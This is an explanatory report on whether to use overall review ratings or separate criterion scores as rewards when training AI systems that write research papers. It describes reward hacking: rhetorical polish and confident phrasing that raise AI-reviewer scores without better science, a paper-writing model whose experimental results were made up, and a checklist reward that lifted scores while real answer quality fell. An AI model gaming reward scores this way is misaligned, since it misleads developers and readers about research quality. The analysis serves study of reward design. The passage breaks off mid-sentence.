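# Overall Recommendations and Criterion-Level Review Scores as Rewards for AI-Generated Research

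## What reviewers score and how a score becomes a reward

In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. Reviewers in machine learning write comments and give numerical ratings for a few separate qualities (the criterion scores) and for an overall recommendation for or against acceptance. Tens of thousands of these ratings are public. Developers of AI systems that write research papers need some measure of whether one paper is better than another, and review scores are an obvious candidate. A developer could reward the overall recommendation, reward each criterion separately, or put soundness first, meaning how well the methods and evidence support the claims. These options can favour different papers, so a system may learn to do different research depending on the choice.

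### The ICLR 2026 review form

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is an annual machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. For the 2026 conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, and ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4% (ICLR, 2026).

Each review has text fields for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions to the authors. It also has five numbers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) defines them roughly as follows.

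| Field | Scale | What the reviewer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 to 4 | Whether the evidence backs the claims, and whether the theory or experiments are correct and rigorous |
| Presentation | 1 to 4 | How clearly the paper conveys its ideas, methods and results |
| Contribution | 1 to 4 | Whether the paper gives the community knowledge that is new, relevant and valuable enough |
| Rating | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 | Whether the conference should accept the paper |
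| Confidence | 1 to 5 | How sure the reviewer is of the assessment |

On the three criterion scales, 1 means poor, 2 fair, 3 good and 4 excellent. The rating, which is the overall recommendation, uses 0 for strong reject, 2 for reject, 4 for marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 for marginally above it, 8 for accept and 10 for papers the conference should highlight. There is no 5, so reviewers have to lean toward acceptance or rejection. The spacing changed after 2025. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) gives the 2024 and 2025 scale as 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, which put the two borderline scores one point apart instead of two. Anyone who trains a model on ratings from both scales has to correct for this difference.

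Reviewers use their judgement to get from the three criterion scores to the rating. ICLR's reviewer guide lists four questions to answer before recommending acceptance or rejection: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. The third question is close to soundness and the fourth to contribution, but the guide assigns no weights to the answers.

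The four reviews of one 2026 submission, *Multi-Sample Preference Optimization for Generative Model Alignment*, show how much overall ratings can differ even when criterion scores are the same or similar. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, hosts a copy of the reviews. Two reviewers gave identical scores of 3 for soundness, 4 for presentation and 3 for contribution, but rated the paper 6 and 4, on opposite sides of the threshold. The other two agreed on soundness (3) and contribution (2), but the one who scored presentation higher gave the paper a 2 overall, while the other gave it a 4. One paper can't establish how reviewers behave in general, but in these reviews the rating contains information, or noise, that the criterion scores lack.

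ICLR's 2026 scores are closer to first impressions than those of earlier years. Authors normally reply to their reviews, and reviewers may then revise their scores. Kargaran and colleagues found that about 23% of reviews in 2025 ended with a higher rating. In 2026, a leak of reviewers' identities led to threats and pressure to change scores, and ICLR reset every score to what it was before the replies.

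Other venues use different criteria. For 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) splits contribution into significance and originality, each scored from 1 to 4, alongside soundness and presentation. Its overall recommendation runs from 1 to 6. ICML tells reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact, but the overall recommendation combines the two. An "accept" is for a technically solid paper that also has high impact on at least one sub-area, or moderate-to-high impact on several. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reproduces a form whose criteria are quality, clarity, significance and originality. The journal *Nature Communications* differs most from ICLR. Its instructions, as quoted in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues,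 2026), describe feedback on soundness as the main purpose of a review and do not ask for a recommendation. The journal's reviews also have no numerical scores, so a developer would have to convert their text into numbers to use them as a reward.

### From a score to a reward

Training an AI system by trial and error requires a quick, repeatable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. For a program, developers can run tests, and for a formal proof, they can use proof-checking software. Parts of a research paper can also be checked automatically. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026), an economic model of what journals certify once AI makes papers easy to produce, lists code execution, consistency, reproducibility and proofs among the things AI can increasingly verify. But a paper can pass all of those checks and still address an unimportant question. According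 to Bichler and Gopal, significance depends on criteria that a scholarly community keeps debating and revising. No automatic test covers significance, so developers use a substitute.

Review scores are one substitute, and later citations are another. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes an AI reviewer whose training target is a paper's eventual citation count, with about 50 citations mapping to the top score of 10. But citations take years to accumulate, and the *ReviewGuard* reward does not adjust them for research area, year or venue, so a middling paper in a crowded field can outscore an excellent one in a small field. Review scores arrive within months, and rejected papers have them too.

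Human reviewers are too slow to score every draft that a system produces in training, so developers train a second model to predict the reviewers' scores. This is a reward model, meaning a model that takes an output and returns a number for how good it is. It learns from past papers and their human scores, then predicts scores for papers it has never seen. One reward model can produce several numbers at once. For example, the prompt in *PaperScorer* (2026) has an AI reviewer return an accept-or-reject decision, an overall rating and all three ICLR criterion scores from a single reading. The developer decides which of these becomes the reward target, the quantity that training tries to increase.

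Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a generator against a reward. The generator writes several papers, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the generator to make papers like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) gives the example of CycleResearcher, a paper-writing model rewarded by a reviewer model built to imitate human scores.

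In one common version, which *ReviewGuard* also uses, what counts is how an output compares with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the score of output $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average and $s$ its standard deviation, the training signal for that output is

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Suppose four drafts score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is 5, the standard deviation is about 2.24, and the signals are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Adding two points to every score would not change the signals.

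This affects which faults in an AI reviewer matter. Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions. The human average was 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and both Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL averaged 7.9. Some of that gap may come from the prompt, which used a different ten-step scale. A uniform gap would do no harm in group-relative training, though it would matter under a rule with a fixed pass mark. Misordering is more serious. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.62, but the other two models' scores had essentially no correlation with them, so a generator trained on either would be optimized for something other than what human reviewers value. Coarse scoring is also a problem, because a group of drafts that all receive the same score provides no training signal. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus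 4.6 all rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none of the three separated papers chosen for talks from those accepted only as posters, a difference that was clear in the human ratings.

A developer can also use scores to select papers instead of training the generator, for example by generating twenty papers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The generator doesn't change, but the selected papers still tend towards whatever the score favours.

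A third route goes through preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two outputs and a label that marks one of them as better. Review scores convert into pairs easily, since the paper with the higher score becomes the preferred one, although the conversion discards the size of the gap: a 6 against a 4 yields the same label as a 10 against a 0. Developers can train the generator on the pairs directly, or fit a reward model to them. The standard way to fit one assumes that the probability of preferring paper A to paper B depends on the difference between their rewards,

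$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

and looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most likely.

All of these routes risk reward hacking. The predicted score stands in for quality, so training a generator to raise it reinforces whatever works, including changes that don't improve the research. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to rhetorical choices that change an AI reviewer's judgement without a corresponding improvement in the science. In that study, AI models rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 submissions under instructions to preserve the methods, results and findings, and some kinds of rewriting changed the scores. Reward hacking can occur without any intent to deceive, because if confident phrasing raises the predicted score, training makes that phrasing more common.

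### Substance, clarity and polish

Not every gain from better writing is a hack. Bichler and Gopal define substance as the work that determines what a paper establishes, including both execution (coding, data work, derivations) and judgement about which question to ask and how to interpret the answer. They worry about presentation only when reviewers reward it beyond what it does to communicate the research. "Polish" has that narrow sense here and doesn't include clear writing. Li and colleagues also accept that reviewers can legitimately value clarity and exposition.

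An edit that tells the reader more doesn't always raise the review score. Suppose a results section leaves out how many times the experiment ran, and a revision adds that it ran once. The paper is now clearer, but a careful reviewer might well lower its soundness score. If another revision replaces "the method did better on three datasets" with "extensive experiments demonstrate consistent gains", the reader learns less, yet the score may go up. Either kind of writing can receive a presentation score of 4.

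The two are harder to separate in data than in examples. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated language-edited versions of working papers higher than the originals and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. The economists seem to have rewarded polish, but Bichler and Gopal point out that editing can also make a contribution easier to assess, in which case the ratings partly reflected better information.

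### Two papers

Two invented papers, both well written, illustrate the choice of reward. Paper A tests whether a known shortcut for training models also works on other kinds of data. It covers twenty datasets with repeated runs and proper comparisons, and finds that the shortcut mostly works. Paper B proposes a new explanation of why models forget what they learned early in training, and supports it with one experiment on one small model.

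| | Soundness | Contribution | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Paper B | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Paper A's profile is plausible for AI-generated work. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which autonomous AI agents produced 936 studies. In blinded comparisons, these studies beat recent human preprints on experimental rigour and on how well measurements supported the claims, but did worse on novelty and significance.

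Now suppose a reviewer forms the overall recommendation as a weighted average of the criterion scores, with weights $w_s$, $w_c$ and $w_p$ for soundness, contribution and presentation. Presentation is equal and cancels, which leaves

$$\text{overall}(A) - \text{overall}(B) = 2(w_s - w_c).$$

The order of the two papers depends only on which of the two weights is larger.

| Reviewer | $w_s$ | $w_c$ | $w_p$ | Paper A | Paper B |
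|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses soundness | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Stresses contribution | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Weighs them equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The first two reviewers agree about every quality of both papers, but their scores would train a generator in opposite directions. In a group of only these two papers, the formula for $a_i$ gives the higher-scoring paper +1 and the other −1, however small the gap, so replacing the first reviewer with the second reverses the training signal. It would also flip the label of a preference pair.

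Pooling many reviewers does not remove the problem. If 60% of them stress contribution and 40% stress soundness, a reward model fitted to their preference pairs learns a reward for B that exceeds A's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A developer who keeps whichever paper has the higher reward will keep B every time, so the 40% have no influence on the choice. Real reviewers may not use weighted averages, and *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) argues against assuming that they do. But it also finds that contribution is by far the best predictor of the rating in ICLR 2026 reviews, so a reward fitted to those ratings would probably be higher for B.

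The third reviewer is the easiest to exploit. A and B are tied at 3.0, so a rewrite that raises B's presentation score from 3 to 4 brings B to 3.2 and wins it the comparison, even though B still rests on one experiment with one small model.

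## The case for rewarding the overall recommendation

A developer who rewards the overall recommendation lets reviewers decide how to weigh a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The recommendation covers the whole paper, so it can reflect reasons that none of the criterion scores cover. Suppose a reviewer learns that the authors collected their data without consent. That may be a good reason to reject the paper, but a reward built from ICLR's three criterion scores wouldn't reflect it, because the lack of consent doesn't make the experiments less rigorous, the findings less new or the writing less clear.

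The value of one strength can also depend on another. A weighted average with 0.4 on soundness, 0.4 on contribution and 0.2 on presentation gives 2.8 to both a paper with scores of 1, 4 and 4 and a paper with 3, 3 and 2. But a sensible reviewer could reject the first and accept the second, because the first reports an exciting result and gives no good reason to believe it. An overall recommendation allows for that judgment, though how often real reviewers make it is an empirical question.

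In one set of scores for AI-written papers, clear writing did not make up for weak research. *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents an automated research system, reports an AI reviewer's scores for 15 papers by an older system, Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2. The papers averaged 3.1 out of 4 for clarity, 1.5 out of 4 for soundness, and 2.5 out of 10 overall.

The recommendation also agrees closely with the acceptance decision. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that, in a random pair of one accepted and one rejected ICLR 2025 paper, the accepted paper had the higher final average rating 94% of the time, with ties counting half and withdrawn papers excluded. The figure was 87% before authors replied to their reviews, and nearly two-thirds of the later rating increases went to papers that ICLR accepted. Part of the agreement may be circular,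 since the records don't show whether a higher rating led to acceptance or a reviewer raised it because acceptance already looked likely.

### Systems that use overall scores

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of rewarding the overall recommendation. Its reviewer model, CycleReviewer, was trained on 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers and their reviews. CycleReviewer simulates a panel of reviewers, in order from harshest to most generous, and gives both criterion and overall scores. *CycleResearcher* uses only the average overall score as the reward.

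The paper-writing model, CycleResearcher, starts from a list of references and their abstracts. Weng and colleagues took the reference lists of 4,152 recent machine learning papers and had the model write three papers from each list. They paired the papers with the highest and lowest average scores, trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one, and repeated the process with fresh samples. To save time, they had the model make up its experimental results.

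This training raised the average simulated score from 5.12 to 5.36. Generating 100 papers and keeping the best had a much larger effect, raising the score to 7.02, above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to papers accepted at conferences. But three human experts gave papers selected this way an average of 4.8, below the 5.5 average for ICLR 2024 submissions. The sample was small, and the experts did not rate unselected papers, so some of the gain from selection may have been real.

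The experts, who had only the text to judge from, also gave the papers 2.6 out of 4 for soundness, between fair and good, although nobody had run the experiments. Any reward computed from the text alone has this problem, whichever score a developer picks.

*AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses overall ratings more cautiously, to filter ideas. The system searches for better algorithms for problems such as packing circles into a square, where a program can measure how good each solution is. Its reward model, trained on 24,445 ICLR records from 2017 to 2024, predicts a paper's average rating from its abstract. If the predicted rating for a new idea is 5.5 or lower, the system drops the idea before writing any code.

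On 100 papers from ICLR 2025, the reward model correctly placed 72% above or below the 5.5 line, compared with 65% for human researchers and 53% for GPT-5. With so few papers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the lead over humans could be due to chance. An abstract also contains little of what a reviewer would use to judge soundness, so a reward based on it lacks much of what makes the overall recommendation attractive.

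It is hard to tell how much the filter helped. In the first 400 rounds on circle packing, it rejected 151 ideas, of which 108 would have failed to run and 43 would have succeeded. Yu and colleagues count this as 71.5% accuracy, but they also report that only 28.9% of ideas for this problem ran successfully. If that figure covers only the ideas that passed the filter, 71.1% of those failed too, and the filter was no better than chance. If it covers every proposed idea, including the 30% to 40% that the filter discards, the filter was useful, because 41% to 48% of the ideas that passed ran successfully, while only 28% of the rejected ones would have.

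A bad filter can do only limited damage here because a program measures every solution that gets through. AlphaResearch narrowly beat the best human result on two of eight problems, and readers can believe that without trusting a predicted review score. Most research has no such measurement. Yu and colleagues themselves note that review scores may not match an idea's usefulness or long-term value.

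The most encouraging results come from *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI system revised the code, experiments and text of 25 rejected and 5 borderline-accepted ICLR papers over five rounds. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier drafts scored each version, and its comments guided the next round. Scores rose much more than when the system got the same fixed instructions in every round. Stanford Reviewer, an AI reviewer that played no part in the revisions, also scored the later versions higher, so the gains were not specific to the reviewer that guided the revisions.

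Many of the changes were substantive. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. The second figure is low partly because Vats and colleagues told the system to keep each paper's central contribution. The study supports using reviews as guidance more than it supports rewarding a number alone, since the system could read descriptions of the weaknesses. No human reviewers scored the revised papers.

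### What agreement with past decisions shows

Developers usually validate an AI reviewer by comparing it with human scores or decisions. Some of these comparisons say little about whether it can rank papers. In one test, Weng and colleagues asked how well a single score predicts the average of a paper's other reviewers. Individual human reviewers had a mean squared error of 2.34 and CycleReviewer had 1.43, which looks like a clear win for the model. But a model can achieve a low error by staying near the middle of the scale. Arbuzov and colleagues put the variance of final ICLR 2024 ratings at 1.87 within a paper and 0.93 between papers. If the target is the average of three reviewers, giving every paper the same middling score would produce an error of about

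$$0.93 + \frac{1.87}{3} \approx 1.55,$$

most of the way from the human figure to CycleReviewer's. Such a model would be useless as a reward.

The same issue affects how developers train reviewer models. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, reward their AI reviewer partly for matching the average human rating. If $\hat s$ is its score, $\bar s$ the human average and $\kappa$ the width of the scale, that part of the reward is

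$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat s - \bar s|}{\kappa}\right).$$

For ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, $\kappa$ is 9. Given the spread of first-round ratings at ICLR 2025, guessing the same rating for every paper would already score about 0.9 out of 1.

Accept-or-reject decisions make a better test, and CycleReviewer got 74% of them right. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful validation of this kind. It tests the Automated Reviewer, which Yamada and colleagues built to evaluate papers by their system, The AI Scientist. The reviewer writes five independent reviews, then combines them and makes a decision in the role of an area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees a paper. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that it accepts and the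 share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random guessing gives 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training.

The human figure is also 66%. It comes from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, sent some submissions to two independent committees. Yamada and colleagues treated one committee's decisions as correct and scored the other against them. They note that the comparison is inexact because the papers came from a different conference.

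Human committees and the Automated Reviewer also make different mistakes. The second NeurIPS committee accepted 48% of the papers that the first had accepted and 17% of those it had rejected. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of ICLR's accepted papers but also 52% of its rejected ones. This difference matters if good papers are rare. Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers and 10 deserve acceptance. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 55 papers, 8 of them good, while a human committee would accept about 20, 5 of them good. A developer can change how lenient the Automated Reviewer is. When Yamada and colleagues told a version of it to reject if unsure, it accepted far fewer bad papers but missed more good ones, and its balanced accuracy hardly changed.

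Yamada and colleagues also submitted three AI-generated papers, which people had picked from a larger set, to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Human reviewers gave one of them an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance had the team not withdrawn it as planned. The Automated Reviewer had rated all three below the standard for a main conference. After the team adjusted its prompt to the workshop's lower standard, the Automated Reviewer passed only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured.

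These tests show that an AI reviewer's scores contain information about human decisions on papers that people submitted. A reward also has to rank drafts by the same generator, which may differ less than random submissions do, and keep ranking them correctly once the generator has learned what scores well. For example, if careful researchers also tend to make neat tables, a reward model could predict acceptance partly from the tables and do well on past papers. Once a generator puts neat tables in every paper, they no longer indicate careful work, but they still raise the score.

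Accuracy can fall even without this kind of pressure. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) extracted short research ideas from recent conference submissions, paired ideas from accepted papers with ideas from rejected ones, and asked AI evaluators to pick the accepted paper's idea in each pair. CycleReviewer was right 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. It was trained on full papers, so short ideas are an unfair test of it, but a developer who applies a reviewer model to AI-generated work is also using it on material that differs from its training data. The best existing evaluator, a general-purpose language model, scored 62.8%. A new model that Xin and colleagues trained on reviews, citations and synthetic comparisons scored 67.8%.

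Past decisions can also be wrong. *ReviewGuard* points to rejected papers that later gathered many citations, and a model that matched past decisions perfectly would repeat those mistakes. Xin and colleagues also tested a model trained on citations. It picked the more-cited paper's idea 60.6% of the time but was near chance at picking the accepted one, which suggests that rewarding citations differs from rewarding acceptance.

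### How much noise averaging can remove

Reviewers disagree a lot, which might seem to rule out their recommendations as a reward. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate how much with a simple model. Each paper has a quality $s$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each review is a reading

$$x = s + e,$$

where $e$ is a new random error with variance $v$, and the reviewer records the reading on the form's coarse scale. The correlation between two readings of the same paper is $1/(1+v)$. Fitted to first-round ratings, $v$ rose from 2.73 for ICLR 2023 to 4.21 for ICLR 2027, whose reviews came out in late 2026. The correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

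From 2023 to 2025, the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, while the variance between papers fell by a third. Reviewers had not become more erratic, but a similar amount of disagreement now makes papers harder to tell apart. Drafts by one generator on one topic may differ even less, which would make noise a bigger problem in training than at a conference.

Averaging more readings helps, with diminishing returns. In this model, the average of $k$ readings has a correlation of $\sqrt{k/(k+v)}$ with quality. The table gives this correlation at the 2027 noise level and how often the average would rank the better of two random papers first.

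| Readings averaged | Correlation with quality | Better paper ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 86% |

Conferences don't have the reviewer time for many more reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues simulate a conference that accepts 32% of its papers and ask what share of the accepted papers are really in the top 32% by quality. Going from 2027's 3.1 reviews per paper back to 2026's 3.9 raises that share from 58.5% to 60.8%, but takes about 50 more working years of reviewing.

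A reward model is in a better position because it learns from thousands of papers. If some reviewers are too harsh and others too generous at random, their errors mostly cancel out, and the model learns what rating a paper of a given kind gets on average. Random noise therefore mainly increases the amount of data a developer needs. It also makes a good reward model look worse in tests. At the 2027 noise level, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate at only 0.65 with the average of three reviews.

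Developers could train on final ratings instead, since reviewers agree more after discussion. In 2025 the correlation between two recorded ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. But agreement can grow without anyone learning more about the paper. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their scores based only on their own and their co-reviewers' initial scores. Agreement rose in the simulation, but the list of accepted papers got worse.

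Noise does more harm when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several papers, because a paper can score highest by luck. This may have happened in *ScientistOne*, where keeping the best of three papers per task raised AI Scientist-v2's overall score from 2.5 to 3.4 but raised each of its criterion scores by only about 0.1. That difference is large even allowing for the wider overall scale. The overall score may have picked up a real strength that the criteria miss, or the selected papers may have been lucky.

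### Shared taste for polish

Averaging can't remove an error that reviewers have in common. In the model of Arbuzov and colleagues, "quality" means whatever a paper's reviewers share, including shared taste, so their figures measure consistency and not correctness. To separate the two, split $s$ into substance $q$ and a bonus for polish $t$:

$$x = q + t + e.$$

With enough reviews the average of $e$ approaches zero, but $t$ stays where it is.

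Suppose draft A is better than draft B by 0.3 in substance, but B's polish adds 0.5 to every reviewer's score. At the 2027 noise level, a comparison based on one review of each draft favours B 53% of the time. With 100 reviews of each, it favours B 75% of the time, and with 1,000 it does so over 98% of the time. More reviews therefore make the wrong answer more likely, and a reward model trained on tens of thousands of them could learn this preference for polish very accurately.

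AI evaluators can share preferences that human experts don't have. Xin and colleagues tested eight general-purpose reward models on pairs of one human idea and one AI-generated idea. The models agreed with human experts on only 8% to 41% of the pairs. Random noise would push agreement towards 50%, so figures this low indicate a shared preference for AI-generated text, which averaging the eight models would not remove. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a similar pattern for full papers. AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher, while human annotators in a small check more often preferred the human-written ones.

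Reviewers may let polish affect their soundness scores as well as their overall recommendations. But with only a single number, a developer who sees scores rise can't tell whether the experiments or the writing improved. Developers can partly address this by rewarding the overall score and monitoring the criterion scores alongside it, which takes little extra work when the reviewer model already produces both, as CycleReviewer does.

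## The case for rewarding each criterion separately

A developer who monitors the criterion scores can see that training has gone wrong, but while the reward is the overall score, training keeps reinforcing the same behavior. The developer can instead build the reward from the criterion scores. Suppose soundness and contribution are weighted at 0.4 each and presentation at 0.2. If a generator's papers go from 3, 3 and 2 on these criteria to 2, 3 and 4, the reward stays at 2.8. But the developer can see that soundness fell while presentation rose, and can raise the weight on soundness or drop presentation from the reward.

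An overall recommendation has no explicit weights that a developer can change. It reflects whatever weights the reviewers happened to use, and no one had to defend them. A developer who gives presentation a weight of 0.2 is also making a contestable choice, but other people can see it and argue with it.

The case for separate rewards depends on criterion scores responding to the qualities they are meant to measure. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* offers some evidence that they do. Using a scale on which lower scores are better, participants scored a proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in a control version and in versions with a risky approach, a risky investigator or both.

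| Average score | Control | Risky approach | Risky investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | 1.95 | 3.49 | 2.78 |
| Approach | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.44 |
| Investigator | 1.57 | 1.89 | 3.93 |
| Significance | 1.79 | 2.27 | 1.94 |

The overall score got worse in both cases, so it doesn't show which fault was present. The approach and investigator scores do, although the faults also had some effect on the significance score. A flaw buried in a real paper's methods would presumably be harder to notice than the risks in this experiment.

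### Itemised and overall ratings in human judgment

Psychologists have compared single overall judgments, which they call holistic, with separate ratings combined afterwards, which they call disaggregated or itemised. NIH had refused to switch to itemised ratings, saying that no one had tested the two kinds on scientific work, so Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) did that in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. *The Nonuse of Psychological Research at Two Federal Agencies* recounts how NIH and the National Science Foundation revised their review procedures after a critical government report in 1994 without following, or even testing, suggestions from research on judgment.

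In the first experiment, participants at scientific conventions gave each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. In four of six sessions, raters agreed with each other more when they used itemised ratings. The difference was statistically significant in three of those four sessions and across all sessions combined. In the second experiment, on posters, itemised ratings were again more reliable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

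Averaging is a likely reason for the advantage. If a person's ratings on $k$ criteria each contain an error of variance $v$, and any two of those errors have correlation $\rho$, then the error in their average has variance

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With five criteria and independent errors, the error variance of the average is $0.2v$. It rises to $0.6v$ with $\rho = 0.5$, and is close to $v$ for a reviewer who dislikes a paper and marks it down on everything. For ICLR's three criteria and $\rho = 0.5$, the gain is about the same as having one and a half reviewers instead of one. The calculation treats the criteria as several readings of one underlying quality, which fits poorly with the idea that they measure different things.

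Later work found a less consistent advantage. Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, had people evaluate colleges in two studies and job applicants in a third. In the college studies, combined itemised ratings followed the four listed characteristics more closely than overall ratings did. This partly follows from the method, since a sum of ratings of four characteristics can hardly reflect anything else. A more demanding test compared the ratings with the order people gave when comparing colleges two at a time. Itemised ratings matched that order better than overall ratings with 10 colleges but not with 60.

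The third study tested whether people like overall ratings because such ratings make it easier to include appealing but illegitimate considerations. Participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics when they gave itemised ratings, yet in all three studies they preferred overall ratings. When ratings are used to reward research, polish could be one of those illegitimate considerations. But overall ratings also let a reviewer object to data collected without consent, even if no listed criterion covers it.

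Itemising doesn't always help. Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013) summarises a study in which workers rated aspects of their own jobs. Overall judgments were as good as fully itemised ones, and the worst method was to rate the items first and then give an overall judgment. If this result carried over to papers, it would count against the overall recommendation, because ICLR reviewers give both kinds of rating on the same form. *Inter-rater agreement in the scoring of abstracts*, on submissions to a medical conference, suggests that subjective checklist items may increase disagreement. That would be more of a problem for contribution scores than for soundness scores.

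Separate scores are probably more valuable for letting developers see and adjust which qualities are rewarded than for improving reliability. A reward model already averages out much of the random noise in reviews, and higher reliability doesn't correct for tastes that reviewers share.

### Rules for combining the scores

A developer with several scores still needs a way to train on them. Developers usually use a fixed weighted sum, but they could also multiply the scores or take the lowest one. The table shows the result of each rule for papers A and B from the earlier example, for B after a rewrite that raises only its presentation score, and for a new paper C that is good on every criterion. The numbers in brackets are the scores for soundness, contribution and presentation.

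| Rule | A (4, 2, 3) | B (2, 4, 3) | B rewritten (2, 4, 4) | C (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sum, weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Sum, weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Product | 24 | 24 | 32 | 27 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The sums still order A and B by whichever of soundness and contribution has the larger weight. The plain product and the minimum leave them tied, because A and B have the same two scores, swapped. C never ranks first alone under these sums, but it beats both A and B under the product and the minimum.

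The product favours balance but still rewards polishing. Rewriting B raises its product from 24 to 32, above C's. Improving B's soundness by a point would have raised it slightly more, to 36, so the incentive is at least in the right direction. The minimum doesn't reward the rewrite. It also doesn't reward A for better experiments or clearer writing until its contribution improves, which leaves many groups of drafts with no training signal. These comparisons may also depend on arbitrary features of the scale.

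A sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this can make answers worse, though in medical advice rather than research. An AI judge marked each item on a checklist for each question, and the reward was a weighted sum of the marks. Under such a rule, a correct decision about whether someone needs emergency care can earn as much as a reminder to drink water, and the reminder is much easier to produce. After training, a small Qwen model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, also judged by an AI model, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

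Changing only how the items were combined recovered part of the loss. The physician-criteria score was 34.9 when items were grouped and a group counted only if all its items held. This rule multiplies yes-or-no marks within each group, so the result supports multiplying over adding. But the score was 36.7 when the judge read the same checklist and gave a single overall number, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation. The overall judgment therefore did at least as well as the explicit rule, though both scores remained far below the untrained model's. Reweighting the sum did not help, and on science questions neither grouping the items nor scoring them as a whole recovered much.

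Another option is a constraint, for example to raise contribution as far as possible while keeping average soundness at 3 or more. The training procedure can do this by rewarding

$$c + \lambda(s - 3),$$

where $s$ and $c$ are a paper's soundness and contribution scores. It increases $\lambda$ while average soundness is below 3 and reduces it, to no less than zero, while the average is above. The developer chooses a standard instead of a weight, and the procedure finds the weight that meets it. The catch is the word "average". A generator that writes papers like A half the time and papers like B the other half meets this constraint exactly. Requiring every paper to reach 3 would exclude B, and would turn the constraint into a gate.

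### Whether training applies the chosen weights

A criterion's influence on training depends partly on how widely its scores vary, not only on its assigned weight. If a reward model's soundness scores all fall between 2.4 and 2.8 while its presentation scores run from 2 to 4, presentation will decide most comparisons even at a lower weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) makes the general point that an AI judge can correctly tell good from bad on every criterion but score them further apart on some criteria than on others, so criteria with equal weights contribute unequally.

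Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, put each score on a common scale before adding them. They apply the earlier formula for $a_i$ to each criterion separately and only then take the weighted sum. This also changes how strongly a contested comparison counts. In a group of only A and B, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A gets +1 on soundness, −1 on contribution and nothing on presentation, so its signal is

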